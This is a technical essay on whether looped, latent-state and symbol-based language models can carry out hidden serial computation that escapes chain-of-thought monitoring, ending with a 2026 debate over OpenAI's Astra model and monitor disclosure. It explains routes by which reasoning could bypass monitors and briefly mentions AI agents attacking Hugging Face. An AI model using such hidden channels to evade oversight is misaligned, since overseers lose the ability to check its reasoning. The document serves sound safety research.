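A cache shared between loops, like Huginn's memory-saving option, can get around the loop cap that all these methods treat as a limit on hidden computation. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, argues that a cap on loops per token does not limit the hidden computation across a whole text when the cache is shared this way. The written tokens could then in theory be filler while the reasoning continued in the cache.

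In a model with four layers and a cap of four loops, the first layer runs at steps 1, 5, 9 and 13 of each pass. If each loop has its own cache, later tokens can use what this layer stores at step 13 only at their own step 13, so no hidden path is longer than 16 layers, however long the text is.

Now suppose that all the loops share one cache, which keeps only the entries from the last loop. At step 1, a new token reads what the previous token stored at step 13, and that entry already depends on 12 layers of computation. The new token runs 12 more layers before it reaches step 13 and stores an entry for the token after it. Each token therefore lengthens the path by 12 layers, and the last token can use all 16. For a text of N tokens,

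longest hidden path = 12 × (N − 1) + 16 layers

After a thousand tokens the total is 12,004 layers, although no token has looped more than four times. The same arrangement in the larger Ouro would add 144 layers per token, or about 144,000 after a thousand tokens.

Ouro does not share its cache in training. Training processes all the tokens of a text together, one loop at a time, whereas the shared cache would require each token to finish its last loop before the next could start. Zhu and colleagues also keep separate caches while the model reads the prompt, because sharing there cost more than ten points on GSM8K. They did, however, test sharing while the model generates its answer, since it cuts the memory needed to a quarter:

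| Cache used when generating | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hidden path grows with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each loop | 78.9% | 82.4% | No |
| Last loop only | 78.9% | 80.4% | Yes |
| Average of all loops | 78.7% | 78.5% | Yes |
| First loop only | 18.7% | 8.4% | No |

Only one memory-saving option keeps the path short, and it makes the model nearly useless. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the last loop's cache entries, which allows the longer path. The model does at least as well with separate caches, which don't allow it, so their scores are no evidence that Ouro uses the longer path for extra reasoning. Ouro also had no chance to learn to use that path during training.

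The same comparison could be used to test other models. If a model performs worse when the operator switches from a shared cache to separate ones, the model may depend on hidden computation that carries over from token to token. The drop could also have a simpler cause, such as the model working poorly with a kind of cache it wasn't trained with.

Copying entries between loops is not always a problem. When a token stops early, it leaves no entries for the loops it skipped. Wu and colleagues filled these gaps with the entries from the token's last completed loop. Later tokens in a later loop then read entries from an earlier one, so information still moves only forward and the path does not grow with the text.

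## Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer: hidden states passed between steps

Looped models that share a cache between loops can carry hidden computation from token to token as a side effect of saving memory. Other designs do this deliberately by feeding the model's final hidden state back into the bottom of the network at the next step. This removes the second premise, that computation beyond the limit of a single pass can continue only through text.

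### Reasoning without choosing words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known design of this kind, called Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"). An ordinary model turns its last hidden state h into probabilities, samples a token, and looks up that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. Coconut can skip the sampling and use h directly:

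ordinary step: next input = emb(sampled token)

hidden step: next input = h

This is possible because h has as many entries as an embedding. A marker after the question switches the model into hidden mode, and a second marker switches it back to writing text.

Hao and colleagues give two reasons for passing hidden states between steps instead of words. Most words in a written solution only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. Sampling a word also commits the model to one continuation, whereas a vector might represent several.

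### Replacing written steps in stages

Coconut starts from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trains it on questions with written solutions. The model first learns to write out the full solutions. Stage k of the training then replaces the first k written steps with k × c hidden steps, where c is the number of hidden steps per written one. For a four-step solution with c set to 2, the first stage has two hidden steps followed by written steps 2, 3 and 4. The second has four hidden steps followed by written steps 3 and 4. By the last stage, the model writes only the answer.

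The loss covers only the remaining text, so it does not specify what a hidden step should contain. Training favours whatever states help the model predict the later text, even if they do not resemble the deleted sentences.

Sampling normally blocks the gradient because the choice of token is discrete. Hidden states are continuous, so the gradient of the loss on the answer can flow back through every hidden step. With n hidden steps, training takes n + 1 forward passes in sequence, because each pass needs the hidden state from the previous one.

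In the main experiments, Hao and colleagues fixed the number of hidden steps at six. For arithmetic, they used two hidden steps per written step over three stages, then deleted any remaining written steps. For logic, they used one hidden step per written step, and no solution had more than six written steps. They also tried a classifier that determined when to stop, which worked about as well, but chose the fixed number for simplicity. So the Coconut models they tested did a bounded amount of hidden computation, much like a looped model with a cap on its loops.

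### Results on arithmetic and logic

Hao and colleagues tested arithmetic with GSM8K and short logical deductions with ProntoQA. They also built a harder test, ProsQA, in which a model has to find a route through many statements of the form "every yumpus is a rempus", most of which do not lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
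| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Stages, with pause tokens as the hidden steps | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Stages, with no hidden steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on arithmetic, but it used only about 8 steps and tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, it scored almost twenty points higher.

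The last two rows show that nearly all of Coconut's lead on ProsQA came from the training schedule. A pause token is a fixed, meaningless token that gives the model extra positions to compute in but returns nothing from the top of the network to the bottom. With the same staged training, pause tokens did as well as hidden states on ProsQA, within the margin of error, and leaving out the hidden steps altogether lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Hao and colleagues accept that the amount of computation may not be what limits models on the two logic tests. GSM8K is better evidence that hidden states help, since Coconut beat the pause tokens by ten points there and improved steadily as c rose from 0 to 2.

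### Whether the hidden steps search

Hao and colleagues claim that the hidden steps behave like a breadth-first search, which explores every option at one distance before going further. To test this on ProsQA, they made the model start writing after one or two hidden steps and measured the probability it gave to each possible next concept. One problem, about a character called Alex, had four possible first moves. After one hidden step, the most probable was "lempus", at 0.33. A greedy search would have continued from there, but after two steps the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch.

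Across the whole test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first hidden step than after the second. The model was also better at judging concepts near the end of a branch than concepts far from the end. Hao and colleagues infer that the model benefits from delaying its choice until it has looked further ahead.

These measurements are consistent with a search, but also with a simpler explanation. Any predictor that has not yet computed the next step will divide its probability among the candidates. The switch to another branch shows that the model revised its estimate, but not that the hidden state had stored both branches, because the model can reread the question at every step and could have computed the answer afresh. The versions with pause tokens or no hidden steps solved nearly as many problems, so a high score does not require a search that runs from one hidden step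 to the next.

Later theoretical work that Hao and colleagues cite supports the possibility of such a search. It shows that one continuous state can hold several paths at once and that this is more efficient than written reasoning on certain tasks. It also shows how Coconut's training could produce such states. Decoding provides some evidence too. When Hao and colleagues converted the first hidden step of an arithmetic problem into tokens, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation.

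In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden steps affect the answer. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, either to write out their reasoning or to use five hidden steps. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and swapped the reasoning between questions.

| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after the swap | Hidden steps: accuracy before and after the swap |
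|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

In a second test, they shifted the models' internal states so that harmful requests would look harmless. Llama 3 8B complied half the time when they shifted the states for written reasoning, and 5% of the time when they shifted the hidden steps. Qwen's rates were close, at 12% and 10%.

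Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden steps are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere. This fairly describes these models on MMLU, but the test setup makes such a result more likely. Many MMLU questions test knowledge, which a model can often recall without intermediate steps, and the models had learned to use hidden steps only on logic problems. Written reasoning about the wrong question also actively misleads a model, while an unfamiliar vector may not. The swap would be more informative on GSM8K, where hidden states did improve Coconut's score.

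*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, also disputes the common view that a model uses its hidden steps as a scratchpad, arguing on causal grounds that the model's weights matter more. So the case that Coconut's hidden steps carry out a search is weak, and the case that they sometimes do useful work rests mainly on arithmetic tasks.

### How hidden steps multiply the depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the opaque depth that such a design allows from the depth of one pass. With L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, a pass has a depth that grows as L × (log T + log D). In Coconut, the output of each hidden step is the input to the next, so the longest path runs through every pass in turn:

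opaque serial depth = O(L × steps × (log T + log D))

The O means the formula omits constant factors, so it gives a growth rate but no actual figure. The formula also assumes that people cannot read the hidden states. If people could reliably decode them into tokens, each step would break the path, and the number of steps would drop out of the formula.

The formula of Sheffield and colleagues includes the constants. The 120-layer model from the Gemma 3 section has a depth of 10,680 for one pass, so 100 hidden steps give

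100 × 10,680 = 1,068,000

which is more than sixty times the depth of any open-weight model that reasons in text. (The pass that produces the first readable token adds another 10,680.)

Coconut as tested fell far short of this. It used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, giving a depth of 804 per pass. Seven passes give a depth of 5,628, about the same as one ordinary pass of Gemma 3 27B by the same measure. The experiments show that a model can learn to use hidden steps, but only at a total depth that ordinary models already reach.

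### Memory that stores activations

Some systems keep a memory between queries. Written notes in that memory add no opaque depth, but if it holds activation vectors, a model can read an entry, compute further and write the result back. The next query can then continue from that result without anyone having read it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that L, T and D cannot bound the depth of such a system, because those numbers describe a single run and the chain can continue over any number of runs. If each query adds one pass of the 120-layer model to the chain, a thousand queries give a depth of 10.7 million and a million queries give 10.7 billion. They expect any bound based on the number of queries or writes to be too high to offer assurance. Capping loops or hidden steps within a query would not help either.

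Sheffield and colleagues find slow loops of this kind somewhat less worrying than Coconut's, though still worrying. They mention an alternative definition that would exclude hidden loops that run only about once a day or once a week. They also note that the same sort of chain arises when a group of agents exchange hidden states, or when a model updates its own weights while working on a problem.

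### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut writes no tokens during its hidden steps, whereas the model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes a token at every step and also passes its hidden state to the next step. The paper starts from how little information a sampled token carries. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, while the top-layer state it comes from has 1,536 numbers in the paper's model.

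The model combines the embedding e of the new token with the previous top-layer state h:

next input = (W_H · h) × σ(W_G · e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Because σ gives values between 0 and 1, the token determines how much of each entry of the transformed hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token and leaves the attention layers and cache unchanged. Other groups proposed similar designs in 2026, some of which feed a state from a late middle layer back to an early one.

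Wang and colleagues stress that the total serial depth of generation does not grow. An ordinary model also runs its passes in sequence, but only readable tokens link them. Here hidden states link them too, so the opaque part of the computation can grow from one pass to the whole sequence. By the Redwood formula, their 24-layer model has a depth of about 1,776 for one pass. The hidden path reaches about 746,000 over 420 tokens, the average solution length in one of their tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor and suggest developing monitors that read the hidden states.

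### Training it in parallel

Feeding hidden states forward would normally prevent the model from processing all the tokens of a training text at once, because each input depends on the hidden state at the previous token. The Feedback Transformer, a design from 2020, trained on one token at a time, which limited its size.

Wang and colleagues use repeated passes as an approximation:

- The first pass processes the text as usual.
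- The second pass shifts every top-layer state one place to the right, combines it with the next token's embedding, and runs the whole text through the network again.
- A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

After k passes, a state can have influenced inputs up to k − 1 tokens later. The loss covers the predictions from every pass, and gradients flow from later passes back into earlier ones.

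Each extra pass takes as much compute as the first, so they added extra passes only late in training. One schedule used one pass for 75% of training, two for 22% and three for 3%, an average of 1.28 passes. The other used one pass for 75% and three for 25%, an average of 1.5. The largest models, with a billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, which took as much compute as ordinary training on 512 or 600 billion, depending on the schedule.

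The small share of three-pass training was essential. A model trained with only one and two passes became unstable when they ran it for more passes, and its loss rose. With the 3% of three-pass training added, the loss stayed flat over 30 passes, and they saw similar stability at 1,000 passes. They do not know why three passes are enough, and some schedules that needed less compute failed.

### What the extra channel achieves

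These are the scores after instruction tuning for the model with the 1.5-pass schedule. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and mode | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-bandwidth, hidden channel off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| Full-bandwidth, hidden channel on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
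| The same, reading the prompt twice | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The first two rows use the same weights, so the improvement of 0.7 to 3.6 points between them comes from the channel. The comparison with the standard model trained on 400 billion tokens is less fair because that model used only two-thirds as much training computation. Before instruction tuning, the channel gave no consistent improvement on MATH-500.

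When the models had neither instruction tuning nor worked examples, turning the channel on often made their solutions shorter, as one would expect if they kept intermediate results in the hidden state. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples written by ordinary models teach the full-bandwidth model to write everything out again.

### How far the hidden chain reaches

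Another of their tests bears directly on the safety argument, although they ran it for a practical reason. To resume an old conversation, the software has to rebuild the cache from the stored text. Doing this exactly would take one sequential pass per token, but they found that three parallel passes were nearly enough. On four solutions to mathematics problems, the rebuilt keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the top-ranked next token matched 99.88% of the time. A parallel run using the true hidden states still had an error of almost 1%, so most of the 1.2% difference was numerical error.

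Three passes can carry a returned state forward by only two tokens. If that is enough to reproduce what the model computed, the model made almost no use of longer hidden chains. Sheffield and colleagues' definition allows a circuit to differ from the network as long as the outputs don't materially change. By that definition, the model's depth is arguably closer to three passes, or about 5,300, than to 746,000.

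This result may not carry over to other models, because it comes from four solutions by a small model whose training never covered a chain of more than two hand-offs. A rare token that depends on a longer chain would also barely affect the average. Still, the test would work on any model of this type. If a future version needed fifty passes to rebuild its cache, that would suggest its hidden reasoning had started to extend over many tokens.

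### Abstract chain of thought

By contrast, the models in *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) reason in tokens, but the tokens come from a set of 64 new symbols with no prior meaning. The model writes up to 128 of these symbols and then answers in ordinary text.

The symbols start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn to use them. In the first part of the warm-up, each training example contains the question, a written solution, a string of symbols and the answer. The symbol positions can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols. Anything useful in the written solution therefore has to reach the answer through the states at the symbol positions. In the second part, the model generates symbols from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. After three rounds of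 this, reinforcement learning rewards symbol strings that lead to good answers, as judged by another language model.

The warm-up used 600,000 examples and eight H100 processors, and the reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes on up to 32. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens generated per problem in brackets:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 |
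|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning with reinforcement learning | 92.6% (1,671) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |
| Symbols, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% (144) | 50.5% (174) | 24.4% (3,438) |
| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% (118) | 41.9% (142) | 18.9% (2,849) |

Reasoning with the symbols scored within two points of written reasoning on all three tests and used far fewer tokens. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left the model worse than before on all three. On AIME, the model generated over 3,400 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be symbols. The rest must have been ordinary text, so the model apparently still did much of its reasoning in words on the hardest problems.

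The symbols affect the answer more clearly than Coconut's hidden steps did in the swap test. Shuffling the symbols cut the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the model's starting score, and keeping only the first 32 cut it to 84.6%. Ramji and colleagues take the drop from shuffling as evidence that the symbols form a structured language. They also found that a few symbols became much more common than the rest, as some words are in human languages, but this does little to show whether the symbols have stable meanings.

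Under the Redwood rule, each symbol counts as an opaque step because pre-training gave it no meaning. In the 120-layer example, 128 symbols would give a depth of about 1.37 million. But each symbol is one of only 64, so it carries at most 6 bits, and the whole string returns at most 768 bits to the bottom of the network, less than a single hidden state could hold. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as a break in the path, whatever its contents. That definition would treat abstract chains of thought like ordinary text, which they think might be a mistake, since such chains could be hard to monitor. An overseer can at least record the symbols and look for patterns in them.

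### Why long hidden chains are hard to train

Coconut's hidden chains had six steps, and the full-bandwidth transformer was trained across two. Longer chains need more sequential passes, which take time, and their gradients become unreliable. The gradient for an early state is multiplied by a factor at each step it passes through. Over 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the gradient would remain if each factor shrank it by 10%, and it would grow almost 14,000-fold if each factor enlarged it by 10%. Small errors in the states can build up in the same way when the model runs, so Wang and colleagues added noise to the hidden states in training and controlled their size.

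The model also has no correct value to learn from for a hidden step. Coconut without the staged schedule did worse on GSM8K than a model trained to give only the answer, so Hao and colleagues still needed written solutions to train it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that another method, CODI, trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. Both methods depend on written reasoning, so neither shows how a model could learn a hidden procedure longer than the examples people can give it.

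Reinforcement learning could in principle do that, since it needs only a score for the final answer. But it often has to compute how likely the current model is to produce a text that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary model does this in one parallel pass, while a full-bandwidth transformer first has to reconstruct its hidden states one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose either reusing the earlier version's states or approximating the new ones with a few parallel passes. The approximation would recover only a few steps of the chain exactly, and they have not tried either method in reinforcement learning.

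Abstract symbols avoid most of these problems. Once the model has written a string of them, training can process the whole string in parallel, as it does with text, and compute each symbol's probability directly. That may be why Ramji and colleagues could train chains of up to 128 steps.

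## GPT-6 Astra: recurrent depth reported in a frontier model

Huginn, Ouro and the full-bandwidth transformer are research models, far smaller than the systems AI companies sell. At the start of September 2026, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI was about to release, used recurrent depth, the looping of layers found in Huginn.

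Efrati cited a person who knew about Astra's development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes parts of the report in *Astra is hard to monitor*. According to these passages, the technique makes a model reveal less of its thinking. This was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

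Many safety researchers were alarmed. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had argued that developers should try to keep models' reasoning readable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that monitoring might become difficult or impossible. Others recalled *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems start to think in vectors instead of words ("neuralese") in March 2027.

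Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race into unmonitorability. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had called the news very bad if true. After Pachocki's reply, he said it seemed to be only a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

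OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that, according to the system card, there was a substantial decline in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. Nobody outside the company has established the cause.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Pachocki's on-the-record statement gives only a depth and doesn't mention loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions neither depth nor loops. The closest thing to confirmation of looping is in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), which reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, declined to confirm or deny the reporting. On 9 September, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped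 Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information's unnamed source, and OpenAI researchers as paraphrased by Kahn |
| Its design draws on Huginn's | The Information |
| It runs each token through three or four loops | An outsider's guess from Pachocki's figure |

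OpenAI's staff have mostly denied that architecture explains the fall in monitorability. Pachocki wrote that the trend had causes "not contingent on architecture changes", and Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. Mowshowitz doubts this because the decline is larger than expected from earlier trends. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing substantially.

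On 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-authored, reported that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without written steps. It also found this improvement in models that predicted text better before any further training. Architecture can therefore reduce a model's need to write down its reasoning, but this finding does not show how much the loops contributed in Astra.

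### What a factor of two bounds

Pachocki claims that Astra's depth is between half and twice GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn this into a number. If GPT-4 had, for example, the dimensions of the 120-layer model in the Gemma 3 section, its depth would be 10,680 on Redwood's scale, and Astra's would be at most 21,360. That is more than any open-weight model reasoning in text reaches (at most 17,000), but only a fiftieth of what the 120-layer model would reach with 100 Coconut-style hidden steps. The first premise, that one pass has a bounded number of serial steps, would still be true of Astra.

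Stating depth as a ratio largely avoids the question of what counts as a step. Fabien Roger has put one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 serial operations, while the approximate Redwood formula gives roughly 8,000.

GPT-4 is an old model to compare with, though. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, a predecessor with two-thirds of GPT-4's depth would be a third as deep as Astra at the top of Pachocki's range. Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary scaling to double depth every three to four years, and at that rate a threefold increase would take about five or six years.

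For comparison, they report that open-weight models have hardly grown deeper since GPT-4, except for the recent Kimi-K3, which uses a more sequential form of attention. They would be surprised if any closed model that reasons in text had a depth above 34,000, twice that of the deepest open model.

The ratio doesn't determine the number of loops either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the report, guesses three or four, assuming that the model without loops would be somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. The guess works best if the whole stack loops, but Kahn writes that OpenAI used the method for only a portion of the architecture. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a model with 80 ordinary layers could loop another ten layers 16 times and still have no more than 240 layers in sequence.

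Pachocki also did not say whether his computation graph covers a single token or a whole answer. If it covers one token, the figure would not rule out a cache shared between loops, which can carry hidden computation from token to token (see the Ouro section).

Even a reliable limit on depth may be too high to give much assurance. Experts in circuit complexity told Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that a depth limit is useful for this kind of argument only if it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers, which ordinary models already approach.

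The essay also cites experiments on open-weight models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If that rate held, doubling the number of layers would allow tasks about six times as long. Its author has little confidence in the exact figure, because the models also differed in other ways, and expects an extra loop to help less than an extra set of layers.

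Roger proposed a much looser standard, under which a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. By his count of 400 operations per pass, GPT-3 could loop 250 times without exceeding that limit, and Astra would be far below it. Irving considers this a poor standard. They disagree about how much hidden computation is dangerous, and a more precise figure for Astra would not settle that.

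Outsiders can investigate the question indirectly by testing what a model can do without writing anything. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* separates tasks that need many sequential steps, such as repeated table lookups, from tasks that allow parallel work, such as counting eight-syllable sentences. Such tests can reveal a jump in hidden ability, but a deeper or better-trained network might produce the same jump. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also withheld from the public the setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, which limits what outsiders can test.

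### A loop as a taller network

Scott Alexander defends the reasoning behind Pachocki's reply in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. His example is a network of four layers in which the second and third run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

A looped network that passes each token through eight layers in total is as deep as an ordinary network with eight layers. Suppose that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write down partial results, which an overseer might notice. A model that loops its 100 layers ten times would not have to, and neither would an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. On this view, overseers should worry about total depth, however a developer reaches it. OpenAI doubled the number of layers from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody objected.

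The comparison is fair for a fixed number of loops and may even be too harsh on the looped model, which has fewer distinct weights.

Alexander also asks why OpenAI would not loop the model a million times, since looping needs no new weights. One reason is that every loop uses computation that could have gone to writing more tokens, so a fixed compute budget favours some balance between the two. Another is that models learn to reason in text partly from human writing, but he says developers cannot yet train them to loop until they have solved a problem. Both reasons could weaken as methods improve.

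### The option to add loops

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worries that if OpenAI pushes the technique further, it will have the option to increase the recurrence massively, which would destroy the value of reading the chain of thought. OpenAI wouldn't have that option with an ordinary network, because making one deeper takes a new training run.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July, calls the adjustable number of loops a "dial". He points out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose dial currently sits at a low setting. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he asks for three further facts:

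- whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and get better performance
- whether Astra's hidden reasoning is better than past trends would predict
- whether the design makes it natural to increase the depth greatly in a future training run

The answer to the first question depends on how Astra was trained. Neither Huginn nor Ouro gained from running well past the usual number of loops in its training. If Astra is like them, raising its loop count would help little unless OpenAI had trained it with more loops than it now uses.

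The evidence so far favours few loops in future training runs. Raschka cites Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight looped model whose developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off. More passes brought barely any improvement and made training much slower. Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". But none of this evidence comes from a model of Astra's size, and OpenAI has more money than most developers to spend on making deeper loops work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he considers a gradual slide towards many loops very dangerous.

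### Preserving readable reasoning

Achiam argues that developers should not organise safety around readable reasoning. He thinks it was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. He considers past efforts to protect it worthwhile, but wants researchers to find ways of understanding models that go far beyond their written reasoning.

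Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that researchers shouldn't break a useful method while nothing can replace it, even if it will eventually fail. He also denied that the method is unsound, saying that researchers have ways to measure how far they can rely on it. This disagreement matters less the sooner a replacement arrives. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon and largely agrees with Achiam predicts that, within a year, tools for reading a model's internal states will work at least as well as the chain of thought. Greenblatt expects those tools to overtake the chain of thought that soon only if the chain of thought loses nearly all its value.

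Pachocki's position lies between the two. In his reply he called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile, but said that strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

Mowshowitz accepts that readable reasoning will probably not last, but thinks companies will give it up too soon without rules. If deeper models perform better, a company that keeps its models shallow loses customers to one that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefit of its restraint. He therefore doesn't expect low depth to last, and proposes an explicit agreement between developers or matching commitments. He would support a legal ban on a particular technique if milder measures could not stop a race. He would prefer governments to set such rules, but does not want to wait for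 them.

He also thinks a false belief that OpenAI has already abandoned readable reasoning could by itself start the race, and OpenAI's researchers agree. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. Mowshowitz wants the company to name the limit. Any such rule would also need a quantity that outsiders can measure and someone to check it. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compared the dispute over Astra to an argument on social media about a public company's finances without audited accounts.

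### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research tried to provide both the quantity and the check in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026. Redwood asks developers for three things.

First, companies would regularly report how deep their models are, with outside verification. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, so a company could not hide a deep model by not selling it. It would give both the typical depth and the greatest depth in significant use, preferably as multiples of an open-weight model's depth. An open-weight baseline would avoid the problem with Pachocki's figure, which compares one secret architecture with another. Companies would also say whether their models pass hidden states to each other.

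Second, they would publish evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new method greatly increases a model's depth.

Third, they would publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

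The proposal would require developers to give up some secrecy. Achiam has argued that public disclosure of technical methods helps competitors catch up and should need an extraordinary justification. Redwood answers that a depth figure reveals little about how a model works, and that verifiers could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture, provided employees also had a way to report false claims to the verifiers.

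No laboratory appears to have replied directly to the proposal. OpenAI's November study partly meets the second request, since it examines how architecture affects reasoning without written steps, but it is the company's own account.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had publicly backed Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, both say OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, while Wang says she was told her dismissal was about access to an executive's email. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, but they dispute its account. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate to discuss an unreleased architecture with an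 outside verifier.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code and technical documentation when an evaluation needs them. Someone with both could calculate Astra's depth. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo will assess whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards, which bears on monitorability more directly than depth does.

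## Safety arguments that do not depend on bounded compute

A verified depth figure for Astra would test only one of the reasons people have given for trusting a language model. Other reasons rest on what training rewards and don't depend directly on how many steps the model takes. Most of these support the claim that a pure predictor is goal-agnostic.

### What goal agnosticism claims

Proponents call a system goal-agnostic if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold for every input, and if an ordinary input has only a negligible chance of making it behave like a powerful optimizer. To justify the second condition, they imagine a machine that contains a harmless program and a malicious one, with a switch to choose between them. The machine meets the first condition because its behaviour depends on the switch, but it is not safe. They compare a language model trained on varied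 text to a switch with an astronomical number of positions, almost none of them malicious.

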